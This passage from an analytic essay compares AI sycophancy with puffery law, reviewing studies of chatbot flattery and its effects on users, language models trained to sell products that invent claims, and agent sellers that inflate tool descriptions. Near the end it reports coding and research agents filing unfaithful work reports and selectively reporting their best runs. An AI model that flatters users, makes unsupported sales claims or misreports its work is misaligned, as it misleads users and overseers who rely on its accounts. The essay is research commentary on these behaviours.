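Finally, V is only as reliable as the marking it is based on. A maths answer is right or wrong, but for moral arguments the researchers used scores from an existing benchmark's marking guide. A philosopher who rejected that guide could reasonably reject the verdict that a compliment was excessive.

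### Observers and recipients

A more general objection came before SyPr. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, reviewed how researchers measured sycophancy and found five main methods:

- giving the model a made-up profile of the user
- asking "Are you sure?"
- putting misleading keywords in a question
- making false statements about an image
- having another model judge the replies

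None of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceived the behaviour, although the word "sycophancy" implies an attempt to win somebody's favour. They recommend narrower terms, such as "agreeableness bias", when such evidence is missing.

For agreement, this is partly a dispute about words, since a model that abandons a correct answer has made a mistake whether or not the user feels flattered. The objection matters more for praise, because a compliment's effect depends on how the recipient takes it. For example, SyPr would probably count "Great question!" as mild praise, although most people hear it as just enthusiasm.

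SyPr partly answers Batzner and colleagues because people decided which praise was excessive, but they judged as observers and the users were invented. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) studied perception more directly. In three samples, 877 people read conversations between a chatbot and somebody else and rated the chatbot. Their ratings separated into uncritical agreement, "obsequiousness" (which includes excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement.

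In the two samples that used the finished scale, readers trusted a chatbot more when they found it excited, with correlations of about 0.25. They trusted it less when they found it obsequious, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.34. These results support treating enthusiasm and flattery separately. They don't show that flattery puts off the person who receives it, because people notice excessive praise more easily when it is for a stranger's essay than when it is for their own.

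### Praise and agreement inside a model

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether praise and agreement come from the same internal process. If so, developers could reduce both by training against either. The tests used simple sums and facts; in a typical example, the user says that 18 − 12 = 5. The researchers varied whether the user was right, whether the reply agreed, and whether it included a compliment.

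For each behaviour, they found a direction in the model's internal activity, much as Yang and colleagues did when tracing sycophancy through training. The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to those for correct and mistaken agreement, so shifting the model's activity along the praise direction barely shifts it along the other two.

The researchers then added each direction to the model's activity while it was answering. In Qwen3 30B, adding the praise direction changed the measured rate of praise by 9.3 percentage points on average, while the larger of its two effects on agreement averaged 0.4 points. The effects were less separate in a small Llama model, where the figures were 38.8 and 7.9 points.

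This is causal evidence, but from an artificial setting. The researchers wrote the compliments into the replies themselves. They treated all of them as excessive because they had introduced the user as a professor, and subtracting 12 from 18 is too easy to justify calling a professor brilliant. To measure praise after the intervention, they had the model complete the phrase "you are" with an adjective. The experiment separates praise from agreement, but it doesn't distinguish deserved praise from undeserved praise.

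In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) prompted a Gemma 2 model to give in to users for three different reasons, which were warmth, a wish for approval and fear of conflict. The approval-seeking version, which relied on flattery, was the most distinct inside the model, but all three shared one dominant direction. This fits the earlier result, because all three versions involved agreeing with the user. Flattery may share some internal mechanisms with agreement when a model does both at once, even though a developer can adjust one without much affecting the other.

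Training a model to stand by correct answers therefore may not reduce its undeserved praise, so developers should test the two behaviors separately.

### A conflict with puffery law

In the SyPr results, excess praise was most common on moral reasoning, where there is no agreed answer, and rarest on chemistry and economics, where there is an answer key. Courts are similarly most lenient towards claims that nobody can check, such as a seller's description of a product as "nuanced", which would be typical puffery.

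Some of this contrast could come from the test itself. Quality scores are less certain for moral arguments, and users who offered empty sayings said they found them profound, which invited the model to agree. But human labelers, who judged each reply as a whole without applying the formula, found the same pattern. They found excess praise in 49.6% of GPT-5.4's replies on moral reasoning, 1.0% on chemistry and none on economics. They found it in 29.6% of Claude's replies on moral reasoning, well below SyPr's 41.9%, so the size of the gap between subjects is less certain than its direction. Training may help explain the gap, since raters in two of the three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied preferred validation even when nobody could verify the user's claim.

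Claude's replies on school maths are a partial exception. The rate of excess praise there was 17.0% by the human labels, although anyone can check the answers. In one example, Claude told an engineer "Great work!" for solving a simple arithmetic problem. The engineer knows that the sum was easy, so the compliment is patronising but unlikely to mislead. The therapist who is told that her shallow argument is unusually nuanced can't judge the praise as easily, so she is more likely to end up with a false belief. Both compliments count as excess under SyPr, but puffery law would more readily excuse the one to the therapist.

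Tushnet's account of the doctrine helps explain the mismatch. A court has no manageable way to decide whether a single use of "nuanced" is false, but a developer can check thousands of replies to see whether a model applies the word about as often to the worst arguments as to the best.

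## Whether people discount a chatbot's flattery: the 2026 Science study

Excessive praise does little harm if nobody gives it weight, and puffery law presumes that sensible people give it none. Testing that presumption on chatbots requires separating three responses. A user notices flattery when she recognises that the praise is excessive, discounts it when she gives it less weight for that reason, and acts on it when it changes what she does, for example if she submits an essay she would otherwise have revised.

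Any of these can happen without the others. The user quoted in the headline of TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits* notices the flattery and enjoys it anyway. Someone might tell a researcher that she distrusts a chatbot's approval and still leave the conversation more sure of herself. Most experiments measure only one or two of the three.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in March, examines what the researchers call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, views or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you", it rejects their statement but still takes their side. The study therefore concerns approval of people's conduct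 more than praise of their work.

### How often models took the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first tested 11 models. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists them as GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven freely downloadable models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. The tests ran from March to August 2025, so the results apply to an earlier generation of chatbots.

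The models responded to three collections of text:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human answer from Reddit or a professional columnist
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong
- 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document

For the advice requests and the harmful actions, GPT-4o labelled whether each reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The researchers divided the number of endorsements by the number of replies that took an explicit position either way, leaving out neutral replies and those that only implied approval. For the median model, this left 885 of the 3,027 advice replies, so the published rates describe fewer than a third of the answers. They report that other ways of counting gave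 the same overall pattern.

The models had to give only a verdict on each Reddit post. They cleared the poster in 51% of cases on average. The human rate was 0% because the researchers kept only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A model that erred at random would therefore also have scored above zero.

The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", is a difference in percentage points, as The Decoder reads it. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives the related result for advice requests as "48 percent more than humans did", which most readers would take as a relative increase. The paper's chart shows that the percentage-point reading is right. People endorsed the user's action in 39% of the advice cases, and each bar shows how far a model's rate lies above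 that 39%. The average gap is 48 points, which puts the models at about 87%. A relative increase of 48% would have put them at only 58%. On the Reddit posts, a relative increase isn't possible because the human rate was zero.

The figure of 49 is probably the average of the results for the three collections, which were 48, 51 and 47, although the paper gives no human rate for the harmful statements. The correct reading is therefore "49 percentage points", but the 48-point gap on ordinary advice requests is more informative. On those requests, the models endorsed the user's action more than twice as often as people did.

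### Effects on certainty and apology

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma adapted from a Reddit post. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read a reply that either approved of the poster's behaviour or criticised it. In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns.

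Afterwards they rated, on seven-point scales, how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were among participants whose chatbot had approved of them.

| Experiment | Participants | Sense of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, plain or warm tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
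| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, which is closest to ordinary use. People know much more about their own conflicts than about a stranger's, so a reply is less likely to change their minds.

These ratings measure intentions, not actions. Participants in the imagined dilemmas also wrote a message to the other person, which was the study's closest measure of behaviour, although nobody received the messages. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. The researchers called this analysis exploratory.

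Participants also preferred the chatbot that approved of them. They rated its replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality, reported 6% to 9% more trust in it and were about 13% more inclined to ask it similar questions again. If they had discounted its approval, their trust should have fallen. The study did not track whether anyone came back, so it only indirectly supports the worry about companies chasing return visits.

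In one variation of the imagined dilemmas, the researchers rewrote the replies to sound like a close friend, with phrases such as "I'm here for you". The warmer tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but the verdict influenced them in either tone. This is further evidence for treating enthusiasm and flattery separately.

In the other experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and told others that an AI had. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower in quality, but the approving reply influenced them just as much.

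The study provides little evidence about whether people notice a chatbot's flattery. In the live chat, 7% of participants who talked to the approving chatbot spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, and so did 8% of those who talked to the critical one. If the approving chatbot's one-sidedness had been obvious, its percentage should have been clearly lower. But few participants mentioned objectivity at all, and the researchers didn't ask the others about it. They did ask directly in the experiment with the human and AI labels, where approval had a stronger effect on people who considered its source objective.

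The approving chatbot may also have influenced users through what it left out. It invited them to consider the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, far less often than the critical chatbot did. Judge Pierce had a similar concern in *Vokes* about speakers who tell only the welcome part of the truth. Users can't easily discount an omission, because there is no exaggerated claim to distrust.

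### The comparison with a critical chatbot

Participants were randomly assigned to the chatbots, so the replies almost certainly caused the differences. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a comment in *Science*, accepts this causal link. It is less clear what the differences mean, because the comparison chatbot was not neutral. It had instructions to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

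This is Ben Tappin's main objection in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* He accepts that the experiments were well designed to measure the effect of a more sycophantic AI against a less sycophantic one. But he argues that without ChatGPT, someone who has quarrelled with her sister would probably talk to a friend or her husband, rather than to an AI instructed to condemn her. The friend or husband might take her side as readily as ChatGPT does. Tappin makes the same point about the 49% figure, because the human answers used for it came from Reddit users and columnists who did not know the person asking.

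He illustrates the problem with research on loneliness. People felt less lonely after talking to GPT-3 for fifteen minutes or to an anonymous stranger online, but not after watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. The chatbot looks helpful compared with YouTube but unremarkable compared with the stranger, and it might have looked worse compared with close friends.

Cheng and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism in the paper. They acknowledged that Reddit has its own norms and reported that judgments from paid online workers led to similar conclusions. But those workers are strangers too, so this doesn't answer Tappin's point about friends. They also listed the lack of a neutral chatbot as a limitation. Their explanation, that people often took neutral replies as approval, is reasonable.

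The lack of a neutral group matters even more for whether people discount flattery. If participants had ignored the approving chatbot completely, as Judge Learned Hand expected buyers to ignore a salesman, but had taken the critical one seriously, the two groups would still have differed, and the results could have looked much the same. This is plausible because people expect a chatbot to be pleasant and may find it more informative when it isn't. The experiments show that people don't ignore chatbots' verdicts, but they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism.

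Other researchers have used a more neutral comparison. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which some participants discussed gun control with a chatbot that either agreed or disagreed with them, while a control group discussed owning cats and dogs with a chatbot. The agreeable chatbots inflated people's opinion of themselves, but they were discussing politics and didn't assess anything the participants had made or done.

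### When people know that the praise is automatic

The strictest test of discounting is to tell people that the praise means nothing. Fogg and Nass did this in *Silicon sycophants* (1997), where 41 people worked on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. The flattery group knew that the compliments did not depend on their performance. They still felt better, rated their own performance higher and thought more highly of the computer than the generic-feedback group did. They responded much like the people who believed the praise was sincere.

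Fogg and Nass included the neutral group that the *Science* study lacked, and they made sure participants knew the praise was flattery. Participants still did not fully discount it. But each group had only about 14 people, and the experiment measured feelings and opinions, not decisions.

A much larger test followed in June 2026. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with an approving chatbot like the one in the *Science* study. Some groups saw a banner above the chat throughout, while another saw none. The banner either said only that the chatbot was an AI or warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fuller version of the warning added that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

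The researchers report effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of individual answers. A d of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on any measure, unsurprisingly, since participants already knew they were talking to an AI. The two warnings about sycophancy lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. Moral trust fell by 0.16 to 0.18, while perceived objectivity and trust in the chatbot's competence fell by 0.11. People were also less inclined to use it again.

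The warnings had no statistically significant effect on how people judged their own conflict. People's sense of being in the right fell by 0.08 with the shorter warning and 0.09 with the fuller one, and their willingness to repair the relationship hardly changed. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic chatbot without reducing its influence, and may therefore give false reassurance.

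A more cautious conclusion is that the warnings had small effects on trust and, at best, small effects on judgment. The sense of being right fell by 0.09, only slightly less than the 0.11 fall in perceived objectivity, yet the researchers count only the second as a real effect. Before the experiment, they had decided that an improvement of 0.15 would be large enough to matter. The margins of error for the sense of being right extend to 0.19 and 0.20, so the experiment can't rule out an improvement of that size. It does rule out the fuller warning improving willingness to repair by that much.

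The warning also gave people less reason to discount the flattery than Fogg and Nass's participants had. It said that the chatbot might validate people wrongly, and a user could accept that but still believe the chatbot was right in her case. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this explanation, citing evidence that people readily believe a bias affects others but not themselves. They also point out that the warnings did not make people feel less understood or cared for, and that flattery may work through those feelings rather than through a considered judgment of the chatbot's reliability.

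Research on flattery between people supports this. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Chan and Sengupta's *Insincere flattery actually works* (2010) for the finding that flattery still influences people who recognise it as insincere. Judge Learned Hand likewise conceded that praise makes buyers more receptive even when they don't believe it. If the same is true of chatbots, scepticism protects users less than the law assumes.

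### Liking a chatbot and learning from it

People who discount flattery might also prefer a chatbot that disagrees with them. In an experiment that *Computers in Human Behavior* published online in October 2026, Braden Hall and William Hart asked 438 people to discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot. One version validated the user's views, another challenged them, and a third was a popular model with no special instructions. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees with them"), reports that participants found the validating chatbot more appealing, enjoyed it more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts in more detail. Hall and Hart took the longer, more detailed replies as a sign that these participants were more mentally engaged.

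That interpretation may be too generous. Someone who has just been contradicted has more to explain, so a longer reply could be self-defence as much as reflection. Participants also judged their own learning after one conversation, and the experiment did not measure whether they made better decisions. It measured liking and engagement, which are different from discounting, since a person can enjoy a flatterer's company and still ignore his opinion.

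The unmodified chatbot had about the same effects on engagement and enjoyment as the validating one, so users don't need to seek out a flattering chatbot to get these effects.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found a similar pattern with GPT-5.4-mini. They compared the unmodified model with three versions instructed to be mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic or "objective" (putting accuracy before agreement). In automated tests where a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the unmodified model 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

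People's ratings did not follow the same order. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the unmodified model, but they did not rate either sycophantic version above the unmodified one. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestion that ordinary chatbots already give about as much validation as users want.

Naveed and Fain also looked for effects on what people thought and did, and mostly found none. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week. The version of the model they talked to made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions. However, people who talked to the objective version were more likely than those who talked to the unmodified model to become less confident. This is consistent with criticism having produced part of the gap in the *Science*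 study.

In the other study, 198 people drafted two emails, one complaining about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They got at least two rounds of feedback from the chatbot, which could not rewrite the text, and then revised their drafts. People who used the objective version expanded their drafts more than those who used the mildly sycophantic one. Another AI model graded the final emails without being told who had received which feedback, and their quality did not differ significantly between the two groups.

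This experiment is the most relevant of these to praise of a user's own work, and it measured action directly, through the revisions. Somewhat reassuringly, a flattering assistant did not leave people with noticeably worse emails, but with only about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The task, a complaint about headphones, was also short and familiar, and every version of the assistant was instructed to comment on things like grammar and clarity. Someone who is told "lovely email" and then shown that the order number is missing can add it without deciding whether to believe the compliment, but a novelist who asks whether a manuscript is ready for publishers has to decide whether to believe the answer.

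### Noticing without a warning

Outside experiments, users get no debriefing and often no warning. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite research showing that people generally don't see praise from an AI as strategically motivated. Users who don't suspect a motive have to recognize flattery from the praise alone.

Some people do notice a chatbot's flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what ChatGPT users had written about it online. Some concluded that feedback was meaningless if the chatbot would validate any position. Others lost motivation and began to doubt their work once they realised that flattery had built up their confidence. Others valued the validation, and some used ChatGPT as an accessible source of emotional support. Many of these users discounted the flattery, but the posts can't show how common noticing or discounting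 is, because people who never noticed it had no reason to post about it.

The disappointed users' experience also shows that people can lose useful feedback when they discount a chatbot's praise. A student who learns to ignore all of a chatbot's praise for her essays will ignore the accurate praise too, so she loses a way to find out what she does well. Puffery law has no need to consider this problem, because a shopper who ignores a slogan like "the best coffee in the world" loses no information.

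## Sales copy written by models: from vague praise to false claims

Sellers can have language models write their product descriptions. This copy is close to ordinary puffery because it praises goods to people who may buy them. But the legal exemption for puffery doesn't cover false statements of fact, so it suits this copy only if a model that competes for customers keeps to vague praise.

### Training on simulated customers

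In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) of Stanford University tested this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model descriptions of electronics from Amazon and asked for one-paragraph pitches that would attract buyers "while staying true to the provided description". GPT-4o-mini played the customers as 20 different characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two pitches, wrote down some thoughts and chose one pitch.

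El and Zou used these reactions to train the models in two ways:

- In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the pitch that most customers chose, including the reasoning it wrote beforehand.
- In text feedback, the model also learns to predict what each customer thought of the two pitches. A comment can reveal which part of a pitch worked, whereas a bare choice can't.

Like training on human ratings, both methods reward whatever the audience likes without penalising false statements. El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new products, using GPT-4o to check for misrepresentation.

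| Model | Training | Contests won against the original | Pitches with misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | – | 2.28% |
| Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.60% |
| Qwen | None | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen | Text feedback | 50.5% | 1.27% |

The paper's headline result, a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, combines figures from two different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning produced the 6.3-point sales gain, with a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation, while text feedback produced the 14.0% rise. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more pitches in every thousand. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks it found misrepresentation in 2.54% of them both before and after training.

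The evidence is firmer for a second set of customers, defined by age, sex, education, income and place. Llama's misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58% after training on text feedback from these customers, and the rate was higher in every check after training than in any check before it. But Qwen won nearly 58% of its contests with this audience while its misrepresentation rate hardly changed, so a model can sell more without making many more false claims.

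Even the larger increase, about eleven pitches in a thousand, is too small to explain Llama's extra wins. Most of those wins must have come from pitches that GPT-4o accepted, perhaps because the praise was livelier.

Like the simulated customers, real people preferred the pitches from Llama trained with text feedback, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. They said which description would make them more likely to buy, but spent no money. GPT-4o's judgments are harder to assess because El and Zou asked it about unfair or deceptive conduct in general, not whether each pitch matched its product description. They also compared its answers with human labels for only 20 pitches.

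### The invented silicone case

One product was a protective case for a Garmin watch. The original model's pitch left out the material. Two versions of the model were trained separately, one with rejection fine-tuning and the other with text feedback. The first wrote that the case was "made from high-quality materials", and the second wrote that it had a "soft and flexible silicone material", although silicone appears nowhere in the product description.

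A court would probably treat "high-quality materials" as puffery, like "Better Ingredients", unless the rest of the advertisement made the phrase specific, for example by contrasting the materials with rivals' cheap plastic. El and Zou consider the phrase a grey area because vague praise can inflate buyers' expectations.

The exemption does not cover "silicone", because anyone can check what the case is made of and a buyer may reasonably rely on the claim. If the case happened to be silicone, the claim would be true by luck, but the model would still have overclaimed because it had no evidence.

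### Toolflation

Models can also inflate their claims without any extra training. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using other software) as both sellers and buyers. The programs for sale were real ones that collect data from websites, with ten competing to supply Amazon data and ten to supply Instagram data. The researchers first ran each program on 30 products or accounts and recorded which of 12 fields, such as price or rating, it returned.

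Each program had a seller agent, which saw a sample of the program's output, all the current descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each program. Its only stated goal was to be chosen more often in the next round, and its instructions contained no suggestion to exaggerate or request to be honest. The buyers, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, used descriptions of at most 300 characters to choose a program for each of 360 questions. The sellers could rewrite their descriptions before each of the next 19 rounds.

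Tang and colleagues call a claim unsupported when a description names a field missing from the sample the seller saw. The table gives the Amazon results for the last five rounds, with ranges showing the difference between the two buyers.

| Seller model | Unsupported claims per description | Choices won by the best program | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (vendors' originals) | 0.5 | 63% | 87–89% |
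| Claude Opus 5 | 0.5 | 70% | 91–92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.5–0.7 | 49% | 83–93% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6–0.7 | 47% | 89–94% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.6 | 21% | 87–90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.1–4.9 | 11% | 29–31% |

On Amazon, the number of claimed fields that a program failed to return for most products rose under all five models, from 0.4 per description to between 0.9 and 1.6 under four of them and to 5.6 under Gemini. Only the Gemini sellers went far beyond their own evidence. Several of the researchers work at Google, which makes Gemini, so the result does not favour their employer.

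A database of Amazon sellers' contact details won choices through a false description, though it could answer none of the questions. The buyer never chose it while its Gemini seller described it accurately. From the fourth round, the seller copied the better programs' wording and presented it as a product scraper, and it won up to 53 choices a round. The seller returned to an accurate description twice, and each time the choices stopped until it copied the others again. With the same buyer, the other four models all ended up describing a contact database and winning no choices. Claude's description began "SELLERS/SUPPLIERS, not products".

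As the Gemini sellers copied one another, the descriptions no longer showed which programs were good. Buyers then chose the first program on the list for 61% to 79% of questions. The list was in random order, so on Amazon they did little better than the 28% expected from random choice.

The count of unsupported claims leaves out something like puffery. The judge that identified claims, also Gemini 3.8 Flash, was told to ignore phrases such as "all fields" and "complete data". Tang and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 5 look for these blanket claims separately. They appeared in 20% of the vendors' original Amazon descriptions, always for programs whose sample showed fewer than half of the fields. They became rarer when Claude, GPT, Grok or DeepSeek was the seller, because these models named particular fields instead. When Gemini was the seller, they fell to 1% on Amazon but rose from 30%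 to 48% on Instagram, so the main count may understate Gemini's exaggeration on Instagram.

More specific copy helped buyers when the details were mostly true and hurt them when the details were false. A court might not excuse every blanket claim. Anyone can check a claim of "65+ fields", and a buyer could reasonably take "complete data" to mean more than half the data.

In a shorter test, the Gemini sellers were told, in one added sentence, to describe only what their program returned. This cut unsupported claims from 3.9 to 0.8 and raised the buyers' success from 41% to 94%. Such instructions don't always work. Tang and colleagues report in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) that sellers ordered to beat their rivals invented product attributes even when told to be honest.

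The market also lacked some of the usual restraints on sellers. Buyers had no ratings to consult and could not switch programs after choosing one. They treated every question as a new task, so sellers didn't risk losing repeat business by exaggerating. A real store with reviews might correct some of the inflated claims.

### A reasonable recipient that is a model

Puffery law assumes that a sensible person ignores boasts. In Tang and colleagues' market, a model read the descriptions, and a person using the model would never have seen them.

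Boasts can sway models' choices. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave two small OpenAI models pairs of tool descriptions. One description in each pair contained praise such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". The praise included no numbers or words about what the tool could do. Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of choices by 43 or 44 percentage points, and a single superlative worked about as well as a verifiable specification.

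Praise sometimes led a model to choose a tool that could not do the job. GPT-5.4-nano chose a tool whose numerical limit was too low, such as 5 megabytes for a 300-megabyte file, in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with it. But praise never led either model to choose a tool that covered the wrong region or language.

Models respond differently to the same sales copy, which makes it hard to define a reasonable AI buyer. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, had three models choose between a well-known skincare brand and invented brands with identical specifications. An invented brand won about 4% of the time with neutral copy, 12% with scarcity warnings and 73% with made-up clinical evidence. Claude Sonnet chose the brand with made-up evidence 55% of the time, but only 9% when the claims became more aggressive, while GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 69% to 93%. The law can already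 deal with an invented clinical trial because it is a false statement of fact. Praise such as "world-class" is harder to deal with because it influences models without stating anything a court could find false.

Human shoppers are not much more resistant. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive from a catalogue where a random fifth of the books were sponsored. When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one. When it tried to persuade them, 61.2% did. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning lowered this only to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The persuaded participants may have lost little, since the sponsored books were selected at random and people were about as willing as those in the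 other groups to keep their book instead of taking a dollar.

A court could apply the test to the human user, who might well have ignored "world-class" if she had read it. That would protect a seller who knows that only the agent will read the description. Alternatively, a court could treat buying agents as a targeted group, as the FTC does with patients or doctors, and ask how they typically respond. Judges would then have less reason to guess, because researchers can repeat the same choice thousands of times with and without a phrase. They can also express materiality in money. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes raising the price of a promoted product until an agent chooses it only half the time.

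One can also argue for leaving the problem to whoever builds the buying agent or runs the store. Judge Learned Hand's reasoning about buyers who can test the goods fits a software company, which can test how easily praise sways its agent. In Wang's experiments, showing the tools' limits as separate data fields and removing the sales text raised GPT-5.4-nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%. Hand's reasoning applies less well to an ordinary user, who can't run such tests or change how the tools are presented.

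### Promotional prose with nothing to sell

Models also write like advertisers when nobody has asked them to. Signs of AI writing, an advice page by Wikipedia's volunteer editors, describes the habit and lists promotional wording such as "vibrant", "renowned", "nestled" and "boasts a". One article they cite placed an Ethiopian town "within the breathtaking region of Gonder". The editors have also seen edits that were labelled as removing a promotional tone but added one.

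The editors suggest that models replace unusual facts with common, flattering descriptions. The "inventor of the first train-coupling device" might become "a revolutionary titan of industry", which is grander but less informative. This is a plausible account of how pretraining could produce puffery, but it is based on the editors' experience, not an experiment.

The style has become subtler. According to the editors, newer models tend to avoid plain superlatives such as "the best", although *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) found that superlative adverbs were more common in AI text written to be especially persuasive than in human text. Since 2025, models have more often promoted a subject by listing its press coverage. One article cited a nonexistent news report as a sign that a pancake restaurant in Adelaide was well known. As with the silicone, promotional writing had led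 to a false claim that anyone could check. Readers also have less reason to discount praise in an encyclopedia than in an advertisement.

Some promotional words are accurate, so a list of words can't settle whether a sentence is hype. Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar (2025), in *Hype or not?*, developed a test for adjectives such as "novel" and "innovative" in summaries of biomedical grant applications:

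1. Does the adjective express a positive judgement? If not, as in "the first step", it isn't hype.
2. Is it an exaggeration, like "revolutionary" or "unparalleled"?
3. Could the writer delete it without changing the meaning, as in "we developed innovative technologies"?
4. Does another word strengthen it, as in "truly novel"?
5. Does it appear alongside other promotional adjectives, as in "innovative and creative leader"?
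6. If the case is still unclear, is the rest of the sentence promotional?

An adjective counts as hype if the answer to any of the last five questions is yes. Three annotators at first disagreed about 119 of 550 sentences, and settled all but 13 by discussion. They classed every use of "groundbreaking" as hype, but only 36% of uses of "novel". The test covers eleven adjectives about novelty in one kind of document, so it would need adapting for product descriptions.

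The test treats exaggeration in almost the opposite way to the law. It automatically counts "revolutionary" as hype, whereas a court is especially likely to excuse the word. A writer can answer the third question by explaining what makes a product "innovative" that nobody has done before, but in an advertisement that explanation could turn a vague boast into an actionable claim. The test also would not flag "silicone", because the word expresses no judgement. A developer who used the test to clean up a model's sales copy could remove "high-quality" and leave in "silicone", even though the model had invented that detail.

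## AI agents' reports on their own work

When a coding agent finishes a job, it usually writes a short report for the user. "I'm excited to help", said at the start of the job, claims nothing about the work, and nobody bases a decision on it. But a final report that "the bug is fixed and all tests pass" is as specific as the invented silicone in the watch case, and the user may release the software because of it. The agent has the result of every command it ran, while the user may have seen none of them, so she depends on the speaker's superior knowledge at least as much as Audrey Vokes did.

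She could run the tests herself, as Judge Learned Hand expected the vacuum-cleaner buyer to do. But people delegate work to save time, and checking everything would use up much of the time saved.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose database was missing some tables. The agent added code and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent had changed the code, but the routine it added discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, because each block of instructions began with a comment.

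### Epoch AI's research test

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave agents a much harder job (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new technique for post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. It had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and write up the results.

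Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain when scores were compared after similar training times. A more generous assessment gives 35%, but Sol's method made training much slower. Fable 5's method brought no meaningful improvement. Owen (2026), Epoch's longer report, puts it at 2% of SDPO's gain.

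Both write-ups reported better results than that. When the agents struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which made it more likely that one would score well by chance. If a method does nothing and its scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the true score by about 1.5 points on average. Running an experiment ten times is fine if the report gives the average or at least mentions the other nine runs.

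Epoch also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper.

| Model | What the write-up claimed or left out | What Epoch found |
|---|---|---|
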